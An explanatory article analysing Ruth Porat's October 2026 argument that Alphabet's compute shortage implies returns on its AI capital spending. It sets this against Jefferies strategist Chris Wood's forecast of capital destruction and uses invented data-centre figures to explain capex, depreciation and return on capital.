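# Ruth Porat's capacity-constraint argument for Alphabet's AI spending (October 2026)

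## What did Ruth Porat say, and what did she mean?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is spending roughly $200 billion in 2026 to build capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) and plans to spend more in 2027. Its president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, defended the plan on 12 October 2026 at Fortune magazine's Most Powerful Women Summit. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked her about a forecast by Chris Wood, the global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies. Wood thinks the AI boom will most likely end in "massive capital destruction" (investment that earns back less than it cost) in the United States, as cheaper Chinese models take market share. Porat disagreed, arguing that a company cannot be short of capacity because demand is so strong and also be unable to earn a return on that capacity (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how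 Google is funding AI to win*).

Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) reported Wood's forecast in July, and Wood repeated it in October, shortly before the summit.

Porat came to Google from Wall Street in 2015 (Brady, 2026, *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*). She had been chief financial officer of the bank Morgan Stanley, and she ran Alphabet's finances for most of the next decade. In her present role, which she took up in 2023, she oversees Alphabet's investment arms GV and CapitalG, its real estate, and the ventures outside Google's main business that the company calls "Other Bets". She also leads the decisions about AI's physical infrastructure, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *Google's Ruth Porat on AI's data centers, energy costs, and job creation*, and she represents the company to governments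 and to the towns where data centres are built. She is therefore in a very good position to know whether Alphabet is short of capacity, but she is also defending decisions that are largely her own.

### The full sentence and the clipped one

Porat called it "illogical to say that we're in a capacity-constrained position", which she attributed to strong demand for what AI can do for business and government, "and yet you can't drive a return on it". A company is capacity-constrained when it has too little computing power to serve all the demand at current prices. Porat meant that Alphabet cannot keep up with demand, and that it is therefore illogical to claim it cannot make the investment pay.

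Five days later Shontell returned to the exchange in an essay for a Fortune newsletter, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026). The body of the essay includes the part of the quotation about strong demand, and up to that point it differs from Lake's version only by a missing "that", which doesn't change the meaning. The problem is Fortune's one-line summary of the essay, which ends the quotation after "capacity-constrained position", followed by a comma and Porat's name. On Fortune's *Conferences* page, which lists the magazine's coverage of its own events, that summary appears directly under the headline about the Jefferies warning, and readers who don't click through see nothing else of what Porat said.

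If the quotation ended there, Porat would be flatly denying that Alphabet is short of capacity. That would be a strange defence of the spending, because a company that already had all the computing power it could sell would have little reason to double its spending on data centres in a year. Wood could have cited the statement as evidence for his own case.

Her other statements that day rule out the clipped reading. Lake reports that Porat described Alphabet as still "capacity constrained" as demand for computing power grows. She told Shontell that this demand, from companies and governments and across Google's own products, "suggests that we're in the buildout here now".

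To examine the argument in steps, let S stand for "Alphabet is short of capacity because demand is strong" and R for "Alphabet can earn a return on the capacity it builds".

1. S is true. (Porat said so separately, at the same event.)
2. S cannot be true while R is false. (This is the "illogical" sentence.)
3. So R is true.

The third line follows from the other two, so a critic has to dispute a premise, either by doubting the shortage or by describing a company that is short of capacity and still loses money. The clipped quotation reverses the first premise, and without S, the second line doesn't support any conclusion about returns.

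The fairest reading of Porat's claim is that strong unmet demand makes a good return attainable, but Alphabet still has to earn it. She said it makes no sense to say "you can't drive a return", which leaves open that a company could earn one but fail to. She then said that an attractive return depends on the value Alphabet adds for its partners, which brings revenue growth, and on "how efficiently do we deliver that compute capacity", meaning the cost of supplying it. If a shortage alone guaranteed a profit, she would not have needed to state either condition.

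Porat's sentence also shifts from "we" to "you". The surrounding report makes clear that the shortage is Alphabet's, but the "you" who can drive a return might be Alphabet or anyone in the business. Wood's forecast concerns American investment in AI as a whole, including lenders and smaller firms whose position is nothing like Alphabet's. Shontell makes the same distinction in her essay. She thinks Alphabet can afford such long-term bets and that many companies with less capital are vulnerable. Porat could therefore be right about her own company and Wood right about the country. Read strictly, Porat's sentence is no assurance to other companies' shareholders.

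### Her other claims, and the sums involved

Shontell also asked whether spending across the industry had peaked. Porat said it was in an early phase relative to the economic value Alphabet expects AI to eventually produce, adding, "We do see this as an opportunity that extends for quite some time." She confirmed that Alphabet's spending will rise significantly again in 2027. She also argued for building ahead of need, saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late." Her example was Google's decision in 2016 to switch from putting mobile phones first to putting AI first. Building ahead is a bet on demand that has yet to appear, so this argument is separate from the one about the shortage, which concerns customers who already want more than Alphabet can supply.

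Brady also quotes Porat as warning at the summit that without a collective effort to "fortify the downside risk" nobody will capture the upside. Brady reports this alongside Porat's comments on skilled trades, energy supply and public trust in AI. The remark is about the harm that AI might do, though it could be mistaken for a concession to Wood about investors' losses.

Alphabet reported $91.4 billion of capital expenditure, or capex, for 2025. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and network equipment. In February 2026, Alphabet forecast that it would spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year, as Fortune (2026) reported. The upper figure had risen to $190 billion by June, and in July the company raised the range to between $195 billion and $205 billion, more than double the 2025 total. Its shares fell more than 6% the next day.

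Porat promised a significant increase in capex for 2027 but gave no figure. Management had already told investors in July that 2027 capex would be "significantly" higher, according to Fortune (2026). Her October statement was news mainly because it showed that three months of stock market worry had not changed the plan.

Alphabet is one of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale. The others are mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Shontell cites analysts' estimates that the four together will spend more than $720 billion on capex in 2026, most of it for AI. On those estimates, Alphabet accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of the total.

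### The terms, explained with one data centre

An imaginary data centre is enough to explain the terms Porat and her critics use. Its figures are invented and leave out taxes and interest.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on the site, with $6 billion going to chips and servers and $4 billion to the building, its power supply and its cabling. All $10 billion is capex. In return, the company gets compute, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It can rent the chips out by the hour, or it can run a model on them itself and charge customers by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. A customer who wants a long contract summarised pays for the tokens in the contract and the tokens in the summary.

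If the centre opens at once, takes in $3 billion a year and costs $0.8 billion a year in electricity, staff and repairs, it generates $2.2 billion a year in cash from operations. Free cash flow is this cash minus capex, so it is deeply negative in the first year and positive from the second year on if the company builds nothing more.

The profit looks quite different because accountants spread the cost of each asset over the time they expect it to be useful, rather than charging the whole $10 billion to the first year. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the chips last six years and the building twenty, depreciation is $1 billion a year for the chips and $0.2 billion for the building.

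| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Running costs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cash from operations | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Capex | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Free cash flow | −7.8 | 2.2 |
| Depreciation | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Operating profit (revenue minus running costs and depreciation) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In its first year, then, the company reports a profit of $1 billion but pays out $7.8 billion more than it takes in. Alphabet is in this position on a much larger scale. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet could report a profit despite negative free cash flow because most of the quarter's purchases will reduce profit only in later years, as depreciation.

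Neither figure shows whether the investment was a good one. Free cash flow turns negative whenever a company spends more on building than its operations bring in, whether or not the new buildings are profitable. Profit depends on a guess about how long the chips will stay useful. If the chips in the example last three years instead of six, depreciation rises to $2.2 billion a year and the operating profit disappears, even if no customers leave.

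Porat's "return" is closest to return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit divided by the capital spent to earn it. In the example, that is $1 billion divided by $10 billion, or 10%. Earlier in 2026, when the forecast for the year's capex was still about $180 billion, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, how her team evaluates this measure. In the conversation, which Alphabet published, he also asked how the company makes sure of enough revenue "in a reasonable amount of time". The timing matters because a chip that sits idle for two years of its six-year life loses a third of the time it has to earn revenue.

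Customers often commit to buying in advance. If a customer signs a five-year contract for $1.5 billion a year, the owner has a backlog of $7.5 billion, meaning contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Companies report this backlog as remaining performance obligations. It shrinks by $1.5 billion with each year of service delivered, unless new contracts add to it. A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast, but its value depends on the customer's ability to pay.

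The example also shows what Porat's shortage means. The centre is full at $3 billion of sales a year. If customers would buy $4 billion worth at the same prices, the owner is capacity-constrained, and $1 billion of business goes elsewhere or waits. The size of the shortage depends on those prices, because the owner could shorten the queue by charging more and would lengthen it by charging less.

In this example, capital is destroyed if revenue is below $2 billion a year. At $2 billion, revenue just covers running costs and depreciation, so the company recovers its $10 billion over the life of the assets. With less revenue, it never recovers part of that money. Wood expects cheap Chinese models to push American revenues below this kind of break-even point. Porat sees the customers Alphabet cannot yet serve as a reason to think its revenues will stay above it.

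## Why does Chris Wood expect capital destruction?

Wood has spent much of his career writing about bubbles. He works in Hong Kong and has published a weekly investment letter, *GREED & fear*, since July 1996, according to Jefferies. In 1992 he published a book about Japan's 1980s boom and the bust that followed. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, credits him with spotting Japan's credit bubble, the dotcom boom and the American housing bubble before many of his contemporaries. These successes make his view worth considering, though the list leaves out any warnings that didn't come true.

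The forecast that Shontell put to Porat comes from Wood's latest quarterly report, which Bloomberg covered on 9 October 2026. Long (龙) describes it in detail in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Wood compares the AI boom with the run-up to the 2008 credit crisis and expects a major reset before long.

### How the argument runs

Wood's argument begins with open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented chips. (Wood calls them open-source models.) He thinks the best Chinese ones are now close enough to the leading American models to compete for the same customers. In October he cited an estimate that Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, performs at 95% of the level of Claude Fable 5, from the American lab Anthropic. In June he said he had heard that GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, almost matched Anthropic in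 the corporate market at a quarter of the cost per token. The Tribune's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle* reports that Wood admitted to being "no expert" and to relying on better-informed people. An equity strategist has less authority on this step than on the rest of the argument, and the 5% gap could be in the work that customers pay most for.

In Shontell's summary, Chinese models erode the economics of America's AI spending through commoditisation. Buyers who see little difference between two models choose the cheaper one, and the sellers lose their margins. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that OpenAI would cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned increase. Wood also sees customers turning against "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using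 as many tokens as possible, and in June he expected this to slow Anthropic's growth.

A lab that has agreed to rent $1 billion of compute a year owes that sum even if the price of tokens falls. If the price halves, the lab has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and unless its models become more efficient, it needs twice the compute to produce them. A lab can keep its margin if its cost per token falls as fast as its price, so Wood's argument holds only if prices fall faster than costs. He thinks this is a real danger. By July he was writing that investors could no longer assume large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would ever be profitable, according to Open Magazine.

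The companies that built the data centres come next. In Wood's view, the hyperscalers have in effect made large unsecured loans to OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which makes a profit. The hyperscaler pays for chips and buildings now, and the lab promises to pay for their use over the following years. If the lab breaks its promise, the hyperscaler is left with unprofitable chips and buildings, and this is where Wood expects the capital destruction. He considers the neoclouds even more exposed. These smaller companies rent out AI chips that they usually bought with borrowed money, so they still have to pay their creditors when a customer stops paying them.

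Wood expects the credit market, rather than the stock market, to decide when the AI spending boom ends. According to the slides for his April talk, *Global Investment Strategy and Gold* (Wood, 2026), capex at the four big hyperscalers took 41% of their operating cash flow in 2023 and 65% in 2025, and he projected 84% for 2026. As the share approaches 100%, further building depends on outside money. Lenders can withdraw that money even while every data centre is full, if they doubt that the tenants will be able to pay next year. Wood cites Thailand in 1997, where he says the boom ended because creditors noticed a problem, not because productivity had disappointed.

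He had described the same outcome in June and said that circular deals would make it worse. His example was Nvidia financing OpenAI so that OpenAI can buy Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia's investors lose confidence, OpenAI loses a source of funds and Nvidia loses a customer. Many professional investors share some of this worry. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, cite a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers picked hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

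Very little of this depends on idle machines. Fintech Brainfood, a financial newsletter, draws the same comparison with 2008 while accepting that the chips now running are close to fully used and that AI revenue is growing very fast. OpenAI covers its compute bills by repeatedly raising new capital at higher valuations, much as some American homeowners before 2008 could keep up their mortgages only by refinancing them. The comparison is loose, since shareholders can't demand their money back as a mortgage lender can. But a tenant that can't raise its next round of capital can't pay the rent, so the difference matters little to the data centre's owner.

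Slowing demand is a minor part of Wood's case. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of the most advanced AI, he suggested that the labs might be trying to form a cartel, either because compute had become too expensive or because demand for their models was levelling off. This is a guess about their motives, and his argument about credit doesn't depend on it.

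### Four claims that people call "overbuilding"

Overbuilding means building more capacity than its owners can sell at a price that covers the cost. This can happen in several ways, and a shortage of capacity is much stronger evidence against some of them than against others. The imaginary data centre from the previous section, which takes in $3 billion a year when full and breaks even at $2 billion, illustrates the difference.

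| Claim | What happens to the data centre | Would a shortage of capacity refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | More than a third of it stands idle, and revenue drops below $2 billion | Yes, for as long as the shortage lasts |
| Falling prices | It stays full, but prices fall 40% and revenue drops to $1.8 billion | No |
| Customers who default | A tenant that owes $1.5 billion a year stops paying | Partly, because other customers are waiting |
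| Funding that dries up | The owner can't borrow to finish the next centre, or a tenant can't raise money for its rent | No |

Most people take a glut to mean unused capacity. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) gave some reasons to fear one, including a borrower who wanted a loan for 150% of a data centre's construction cost. Porat's argument is a good answer to the claim that capacity is going unused, because a company that is turning customers away for lack of compute doesn't have many idle chips, though that could change when the data centres now under construction open.

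Falling prices are harder to assess because the price of using a model and the price of renting a chip are different things. MacroMicro, a research firm, distinguishes the threat that Chinese models pose to American labs' pricing power from any threat to total demand for compute. A Chinese model needs chips to run on, and those chips can be in an American data centre. Wood himself used this reasoning in June, when he invoked the Jevons paradox, the tendency for total use of a resource to rise as it becomes cheaper, and concluded that falling token prices should push up the price of memory chips. He was predicting that demand for computing would rise while the companies selling tokens made less profit.

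Wood's argument is weakest on how the labs' losses would reach the owners of the data centres, which has to happen for him to be right about the hyperscalers. Alphabet sells tokens from its own Gemini models, but it also rents out computing power, and a customer who switches from an American model to a Chinese one may keep renting Google's chips. Defaults would spread the losses, and so would a move of AI work from the cloud to companies' own servers, which open-weight models make possible. The Tribune reports that Jefferies had received feedback in June describing such a move. If it happened on a large scale, the queue for Alphabet's capacity would get shorter, so a lasting shortage would be evidence against that route, though not against defaults.

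*Datacenter Financing*, a post on an investors' forum, sets out how developers might reassure lenders who are nervous about a default. They could argue that everyone in AI is short of computing power, so even if Anthropic disappeared, another company would want the same chips and pay the same rate. The figures for the imaginary data centre make this look fairly safe. If its $1.5 billion tenant fails, the other customers still bring in $1.5 billion, and the owner needs only $0.5 billion more to break even, which it could get by re-letting the empty space at a third of the old rent.

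That calculation assumes that the tenant failed for reasons specific to it. In Wood's scenario, cheap competition weakens every lab that sells a similar product, so the remaining tenants may ask for lower rents or fail too. A shortage protects the landlord much less when several large tenants are in trouble together than when one badly run company fails.

Porat's capacity-constraint argument offers no reassurance if the funding stops. Part of today's demand for compute comes from labs that pay with investors' money, and if investors refuse to put in more, that demand will disappear even if people want to use AI as much as before. Her argument therefore directly contradicts Wood's thesis only on whether machines will sit idle, which is the point his thesis depends on least.

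### The Jefferies forecast of surplus compute in 2030

*China AI in a Global Context* (Lee, Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that the supply of compute in China will exceed demand from token use by 119% in 2030, which appears to imply a huge number of idle machines. The report comes from the technology analysts led by Edison Lee at Jefferies, Wood's own bank. Because the forecast covers only China, it has no direct bearing on whether Alphabet can fill its data centres.

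Lee's team estimated how many AI chips China will have and compared their output with the compute needed for inference, which means running finished models for users. They estimated a surplus of about 6,000 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations a second). If that is 119% of demand, demand is roughly 5,000 exaFLOPs and supply roughly 11,000. The surplus is more than half of supply, but even for China the team did not forecast that it would stand idle. They expected Chinese companies to use it for training new models, more inference, or both, and concluded that a chip shortage was no longer a big risk for China.

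The result depends heavily on two assumptions. Lee's team expected token use in China to grow 140-fold between 2024 and 2030 while the compute needed for it grows only tenfold, so each token in 2030 would need about a fourteenth as much compute as in 2024. They also raised their estimate of the share of chips from China's advanced production lines that are usable, to 15% at first and 35% by 2030. If efficiency improves more slowly or the factories produce fewer usable chips than expected, much of the surplus disappears.

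Analysts reported a worldwide shortage of computing capacity in 2026. In a separate June report, Jefferies put demand for data centres well ahead of supply and expected the gap to last for years, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending*. The bank's figures, cited in BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*, show that 8.9 gigawatts of capacity came into operation in 2025, against demand of nearly 21.1 gigawatts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

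Lee's team does support Wood in another way. They found that Chinese hyperscalers' capex from 2023 to 2025 was $124 billion, 82% less than their American peers' $694 billion, yet the best Chinese model was only 10% behind the best American one. Plentiful compute at home would also help Chinese developers keep their prices low, which would hurt American revenues even if every American data centre were running at full capacity.

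### From a glut to a credit crisis

Wood's thesis used to be closer to a prediction that machines would sit idle. Lokmat Times' *Jefferies favours China's AI strategy over US* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Jefferies expected "massive over-investment in data centers" because the big technology companies were afraid of being left behind. The precedent was the dotcom bust, when surplus fibre-optic cable made broadband cheap and online shopping took off. Jefferies thought AI could follow the same course, with the cost of inference collapsing and use then surging.

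AI chips last three or four years, according to the same report, while fibre-optic cable lasts about 25. This makes the comparison worse for investors than it first appears. Cable laid too early can still earn something if customers arrive a decade later, but by then a chip would be past its useful life.

Jefferies already preferred China's approach at that point, partly because of its open models and cheap, abundant energy. Wood's slides from April 2026 show that China added 542 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 57. In November 2025, Wood told a Fortune forum in Kuala Lumpur that Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications, while American companies were spending heavily on rival versions of the same product. Austin reported that Wood found it "completely unclear" who would make money from the capex.

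By June 2026 Wood had shifted his emphasis from the quantity of machines to the returns on them. He warned of malinvestment, meaning money put into projects that can't repay it. He thought the greatest danger to the technology rally was that investors would suddenly realise the hyperscalers and labs would not earn a return, and he said this was a bigger danger than a surge in the supply of chips. He also saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing", which is consistent with his warning because he was predicting that investors would change their minds, and they were still funding the spending.

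In July Wood wrote that capital destruction in the United States, with market share going to Chinese models, had "always been" his base case. The version Jefferies published nine months earlier only partly supports this. It already had over-investment as the base case, but it gave big companies' fear of disruption as the cause, and Chinese competition had a smaller role. The July note also covered the risk of default on hyperscalers' debt. West Coast Stat Views' *Yesterday's Alarmism is Tomorrow's Consensus* quotes the Financial Times blog Alphaville describing Wood's work as "a sum of all fears in one simple, easily ignorable package".

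In October Wood added the comparison with 2008, along with detailed figures on what the labs owe, how hyperscalers report profits on their stakes in the labs, and how much everyone is borrowing. He has changed the mechanism behind his thesis three times in a year, which makes the thesis harder to test. But the facts changed too. The Chinese models improved, debt became a larger source of funds, and a general shortage of compute made the fibre-optic comparison less apt.

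Forecasts for the spending that Wood expects to collapse kept rising. In April he put the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex at $620 billion. Jefferies used a projection of $695 billion in July, and by October the analyst consensus was $723 billion, with $993 billion for 2027. Wood questioned whether the four companies would really spend that much, but three days after the Bloomberg story Porat promised another significant increase at Alphabet.

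### Own the companies that sell the chips

Since 2023, Wood has advised investors to own the "picks and shovels" of AI and avoid the hyperscalers. The phrase comes from gold rushes, in which shopkeepers could prosper selling tools while most prospectors found nothing. Nvidia is paid when a hyperscaler buys a chip, but the hyperscaler has to earn the money back from customers over several years. An investor who expects the boom to continue for a while and then end badly would therefore prefer to own Nvidia shares.

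This worked very well for a long time. Wood's Nvidia shares had risen fivefold by the time he sold them, shortly before the Kuala Lumpur forum. He said the price already reflected extraordinary expectations. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts Nvidia's value in June 2026 at $5.14 trillion, about 50% higher than a year before, so Wood may have sold too early.

Wing also recalls January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Investors wrongly concluded that demand for expensive chips would collapse, and Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in a day. The episode is a reason to avoid predicting a crash too quickly because of cheap Chinese models, but it supports Wood's distinction between the companies that sell equipment and the companies that have to earn a return on it.

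In June 2026 Wood added two makers of memory chips, South Korea's SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia, to his global portfolio at 4% each, and increased his holding in a third, Samsung Electronics, by one percentage point. Hynix and Samsung looked cheap, at about seven or eight times their expected earnings for the coming year. On 28 July, South Korea's Kospi share index fell nearly 11%, with Samsung and Hynix among the biggest losers. IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reported both the fall and Wood's continued preference for suppliers.

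Shares on both sides of Wood's advice fell in the autumn. *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost roughly $500 billion of market value on 29 October and that the chipmaker Intel fell 28.6% the next day. By 24 November the investor Josh Brown was recommending the reverse of Wood's trade, buying hyperscalers and leaving chip stocks alone, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). At the time, a leading fund of chip stocks was down 9%, and the biggest technology companies were at their cheapest relative to expected earnings since late 2018. The falls show that suppliers offer little protection in a general retreat from AI, though a few bad days and one rival opinion are not enough to judge advice that dates from 2023.

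Under Wood's thesis, the suppliers' revenue comes largely from the hyperscalers' capex. If lenders refuse to fund the next round of data centres, chip orders stop at once, while a finished data centre still has tenants who may pay. An investor who follows Wood therefore has to sell before lenders stop funding. He has called timing "the key issue" but has not given a date.

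## Does a shortage of capacity mean the investment will pay?

Wood's scenario includes data centres that are full and still lose money. Porat's argument, if it is right, rules that out for a company in Alphabet's position. Her remark at the summit leaves a step unstated, and with that step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Customers want more compute than Alphabet can supply.
2. They want it because it creates value for them.
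3. A seller with such customers can charge enough to cover its costs and make a profit.
4. So new capacity will earn a return.

Porat stated the first two premises. Lake quotes her as attributing the demand to "the value that our partners are seeing". She did not state the premise about prices, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Others have made similar arguments. In February 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited surging demand for Google Cloud as evidence that the company was already seeing returns (Fortune, 2026). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) called the boom "just unmet demand sitting in backlog" rather than speculative enthusiasm.

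The best argument for the premise about prices is that demand exceeds capacity. If Alphabet is turning customers away at today's prices, it could charge more and still sell everything it has, because customers who get real value from the compute would rather pay extra than go without. Today's return would then be a minimum that Alphabet could raise whenever it chose. High utilization also helps, because a chip loses value at about the same rate whether or not anyone is using it, and a busy chip spreads that cost over more sales.

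However, a queue shows only that some customers would pay more than the current price, not that they would pay the full cost. A restaurant that spends $20 on each meal and charges $10 will have a queue outside, but the queue may disappear if the restaurant charges $15.

Some of the demand waiting for Alphabet's capacity is also internal. In the March conversation that Alphabet published, Ashkenazi said that just over half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to Google Cloud. The rest serves Alphabet's own products and research, whose managers may want more compute than they get but don't bid for it in a market. Meeting their demand can still be profitable. Bajarin, a technology analyst, argues in *Google’s AI Capex Is Being Measured Against the Wrong Revenue Line* (2026) that judging the spending by Cloud's AI revenue alone leaves out too much of what the infrastructure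 already earns elsewhere. But the evidence for those earnings has to come from the profits of Search and YouTube, because unmet internal demand doesn't establish a price for compute.

### A full data centre with a poor return

The yearly return on a data centre is

(units sold × price − running costs − depreciation) ÷ capital

where the units can be hours of chip rental or tokens. A shortage settles how many units the owner can sell, which is as many as the machines can produce. It leaves the price, the costs and the capital open.

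Another imaginary data centre, also with invented figures, has the same $6 billion of servers, $4 billion of buildings and $1.2 billion of yearly depreciation as the earlier one, but is somewhat more profitable. (Ashkenazi gave a similar split for Alphabet's infrastructure spending in 2025, with about 60% going to chips, though her other 40% included network equipment.) At full use, the centre takes in $3.5 billion a year and costs $1.0 billion to run. After depreciation, the profit is $1.3 billion, a 13% return on the $10 billion invested.

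| Every machine busy, $ billion | Revenue | Running costs | Depreciation | Profit | Capital | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 10.0 | 13% |
| Price 30% lower | 2.45 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Price about 37% lower | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0% |
| Construction and equipment 15% dearer | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.12 | 11.5 | 9.7% |
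| Servers last three years, not six | 3.50 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 3% |

A 30% price cut reduces profit at least as much as leaving 30% of the machines idle, because idle machines use less electricity. The investment becomes a poor one long before profit falls to zero, because investors could have put the $10 billion elsewhere. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates, counts the use of capital as a cost of 8% a year. At that rate, this data centre needs $3.0 billion of revenue, and a price fall of about 14% would make it a poor investment.

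Porat used the word "illogical", a claim so strong that one consistent case of a full data centre with a poor return would refute it. The table has several. Her argument still works as a claim about what is likely. She could fairly object that a seller with customers waiting has no reason to cut its price by 37%, so the cases in the table matter only if something could cause them while customers are still waiting.

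### How it could happen

The simplest cause of a shortage is a seller deliberately setting a low price. Research Affiliates argues that AI users pay less than the full cost of the compute they use, and that hyperscalers seem willing to absorb the difference to speed up adoption and keep rivals out. If so, the subsidy is partly responsible for the shortage.

The usual reply is that selling compute cheaply now wins loyal customers later. Ojha, in *Beat, Build, Bleed*, a commentary on Alphabet's July results, points out that leaving a cloud is expensive and risky for a company that has built its data systems, security and applications on it. Google may therefore accept poor terms for six months to win a customer who will be profitable for years. This argument is convincing for large cloud customers but much less so for chatbot users, who can switch in minutes. Google Cloud also reports a healthy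 operating profit, so subsidy can't fully explain its queue.

A high price can also fall before the owner has recovered the cost of the machines. Research Affiliates report that the rent for an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, fell from peaks near $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025. They estimate that an H100 earns a good return for about three years, although hyperscalers spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. If the price in the imaginary data centre falls by 15% a year, the return is 13% in the first year and about 3% in the third, and the centre makes a loss from the fourth year. The average return over six years is roughly 2%, even if the centre is always full.

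Falling prices do less harm if each machine produces more. According to I/O Fund's *Google's Q1*, Pichai reported that the cost of serving a unit of Gemini's output fell by 78% in 2025. If all of that came from getting more tokens out of each chip, Google could have cut its price per token by 78% and still earned as much per chip, as long as customers bought more than four times as many tokens. Cheaper tokens tend to attract more use, but Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that falling prices also shorten the time expensive hardware has to earn an adequate return. Owners who rent out chips by the hour are less protected than Google is when it sells tokens, because a better model doesn't raise the hourly rent on an old chip unless demand for chips also rises.

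Wood stresses that some of the customers are labs that pay with investors' money. Their orders reflect what investors hope AI will be worth, which weakens the premise that customers buy compute because it creates value for them. In March, Ashkenazi answered a similar worry by saying that Cloud's growth came from a wide range of customers, from small AI labs to some of the largest companies, and that existing customers were expanding their use. Ojha adds that existing customers were exceeding their contractual commitments by more than 50%. That is better evidence of value than a signed contract, because customers don't have to use more than they committed to. The evidence would be stronger if the figure separated customers who pay out of revenue from labs that pay out of their latest funding round.

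A shortage can also raise the cost of building, since everyone trying to relieve it needs the same components. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion budget for 2026 to higher component prices, especially for memory chips, according to *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* by anomalyinvestments. That is roughly 15% more money for the same equipment, the increase used in the table. The shortage also lowers Alphabet's return through leasing costs. Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* reports that the company planned to lease other firms' data-centre capacity while it was short of its own, and that Ashkenazi expected this to reduce Cloud's profit margins modestly.

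Porat could reply that higher costs affect Alphabet's rivals too. While capacity is expensive to add, nobody can easily undercut the companies that already have it, and Alphabet saves some money by designing its own chips. This argument holds while the shortage lasts, but afterwards a competitor that buys equipment at lower prices could charge less than a company that bought at the peak and still has the high cost on its books.

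Finally, the shortage may end before the new capacity opens. Customers waiting today may have gone elsewhere by then, and the four hyperscalers may all be building for the same customers. Research Affiliates sees the same pattern in the fibre-optic boom, when each telecoms company expanded to avoid falling behind the others. The demand for fibre was real, as telltales stresses in the investment newsletter *weekend update w2623*, but customers took about a decade to use the capacity, which was too late for many of the original investors.

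Alphabet has some protection against weak demand. Customers have signed contracts for part of the future capacity, and its own products could use some of the rest. It also doesn't have to buy everything at once. Ashkenazi said the company tries to match chip deliveries to the completion of buildings, so that chips don't sit in a warehouse for months. In the imaginary data centre, an owner who starts the $4 billion building today can still put off buying much of the $6 billion of servers if demand weakens. The owner would be left with an expensive empty building, but would lose much less than if it were full of chips that nobody wanted.

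### Porat's two conditions

Porat gave the summit two conditions for an attractive return, adding value for partners and delivering compute efficiently, so she was not claiming that demand was enough. These conditions correspond closely to the parts of the formula that a shortage does not determine. Value to the customer caps the price, and efficiency determines how much the owner spends on machines and electricity for each unit it sells.

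With both conditions included, Porat's argument is much harder to dispute. If customers want more than Alphabet can supply and will pay well for it, and Alphabet can produce it cheaply, then the investment will pay. But this version doesn't refute Wood. He expects that cheap models will stop prices from reflecting the value customers get, so he can accept the argument and still deny that the condition about value will be met.

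A customer can gain a great deal from AI without paying much for it. A company that saves $10 million a year by using a model would pay nearly that much to a sole supplier. If four similar suppliers compete for its business, it may pay little more than the cheapest one's costs and keep the rest of the savings. To charge more, Alphabet has to offer something its competitors can't. Ojha thinks it can, because Google sells chips, models, data tools and security together.

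Efficiency has a similar limitation. Ashkenazi described efforts to keep machines busy around the clock, move capacity between uses, and get more out of every chip. These efforts raise Alphabet's return only as long as its costs fall faster than its competitors'. If all the companies become more efficient at the same rate, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers.

Alphabet also treats demand and return as separate questions in its own planning. When Nowak asked Ashkenazi how her team judged the return on capex, she said it first adds up demand from inside and outside the company, then works out how much compute that requires and what it costs. After that, the team asks, "What is that going to yield?" She said the answer is fairly certain for some investments and much less certain for early experiments, and that the team tracks the results and moves compute if necessary.

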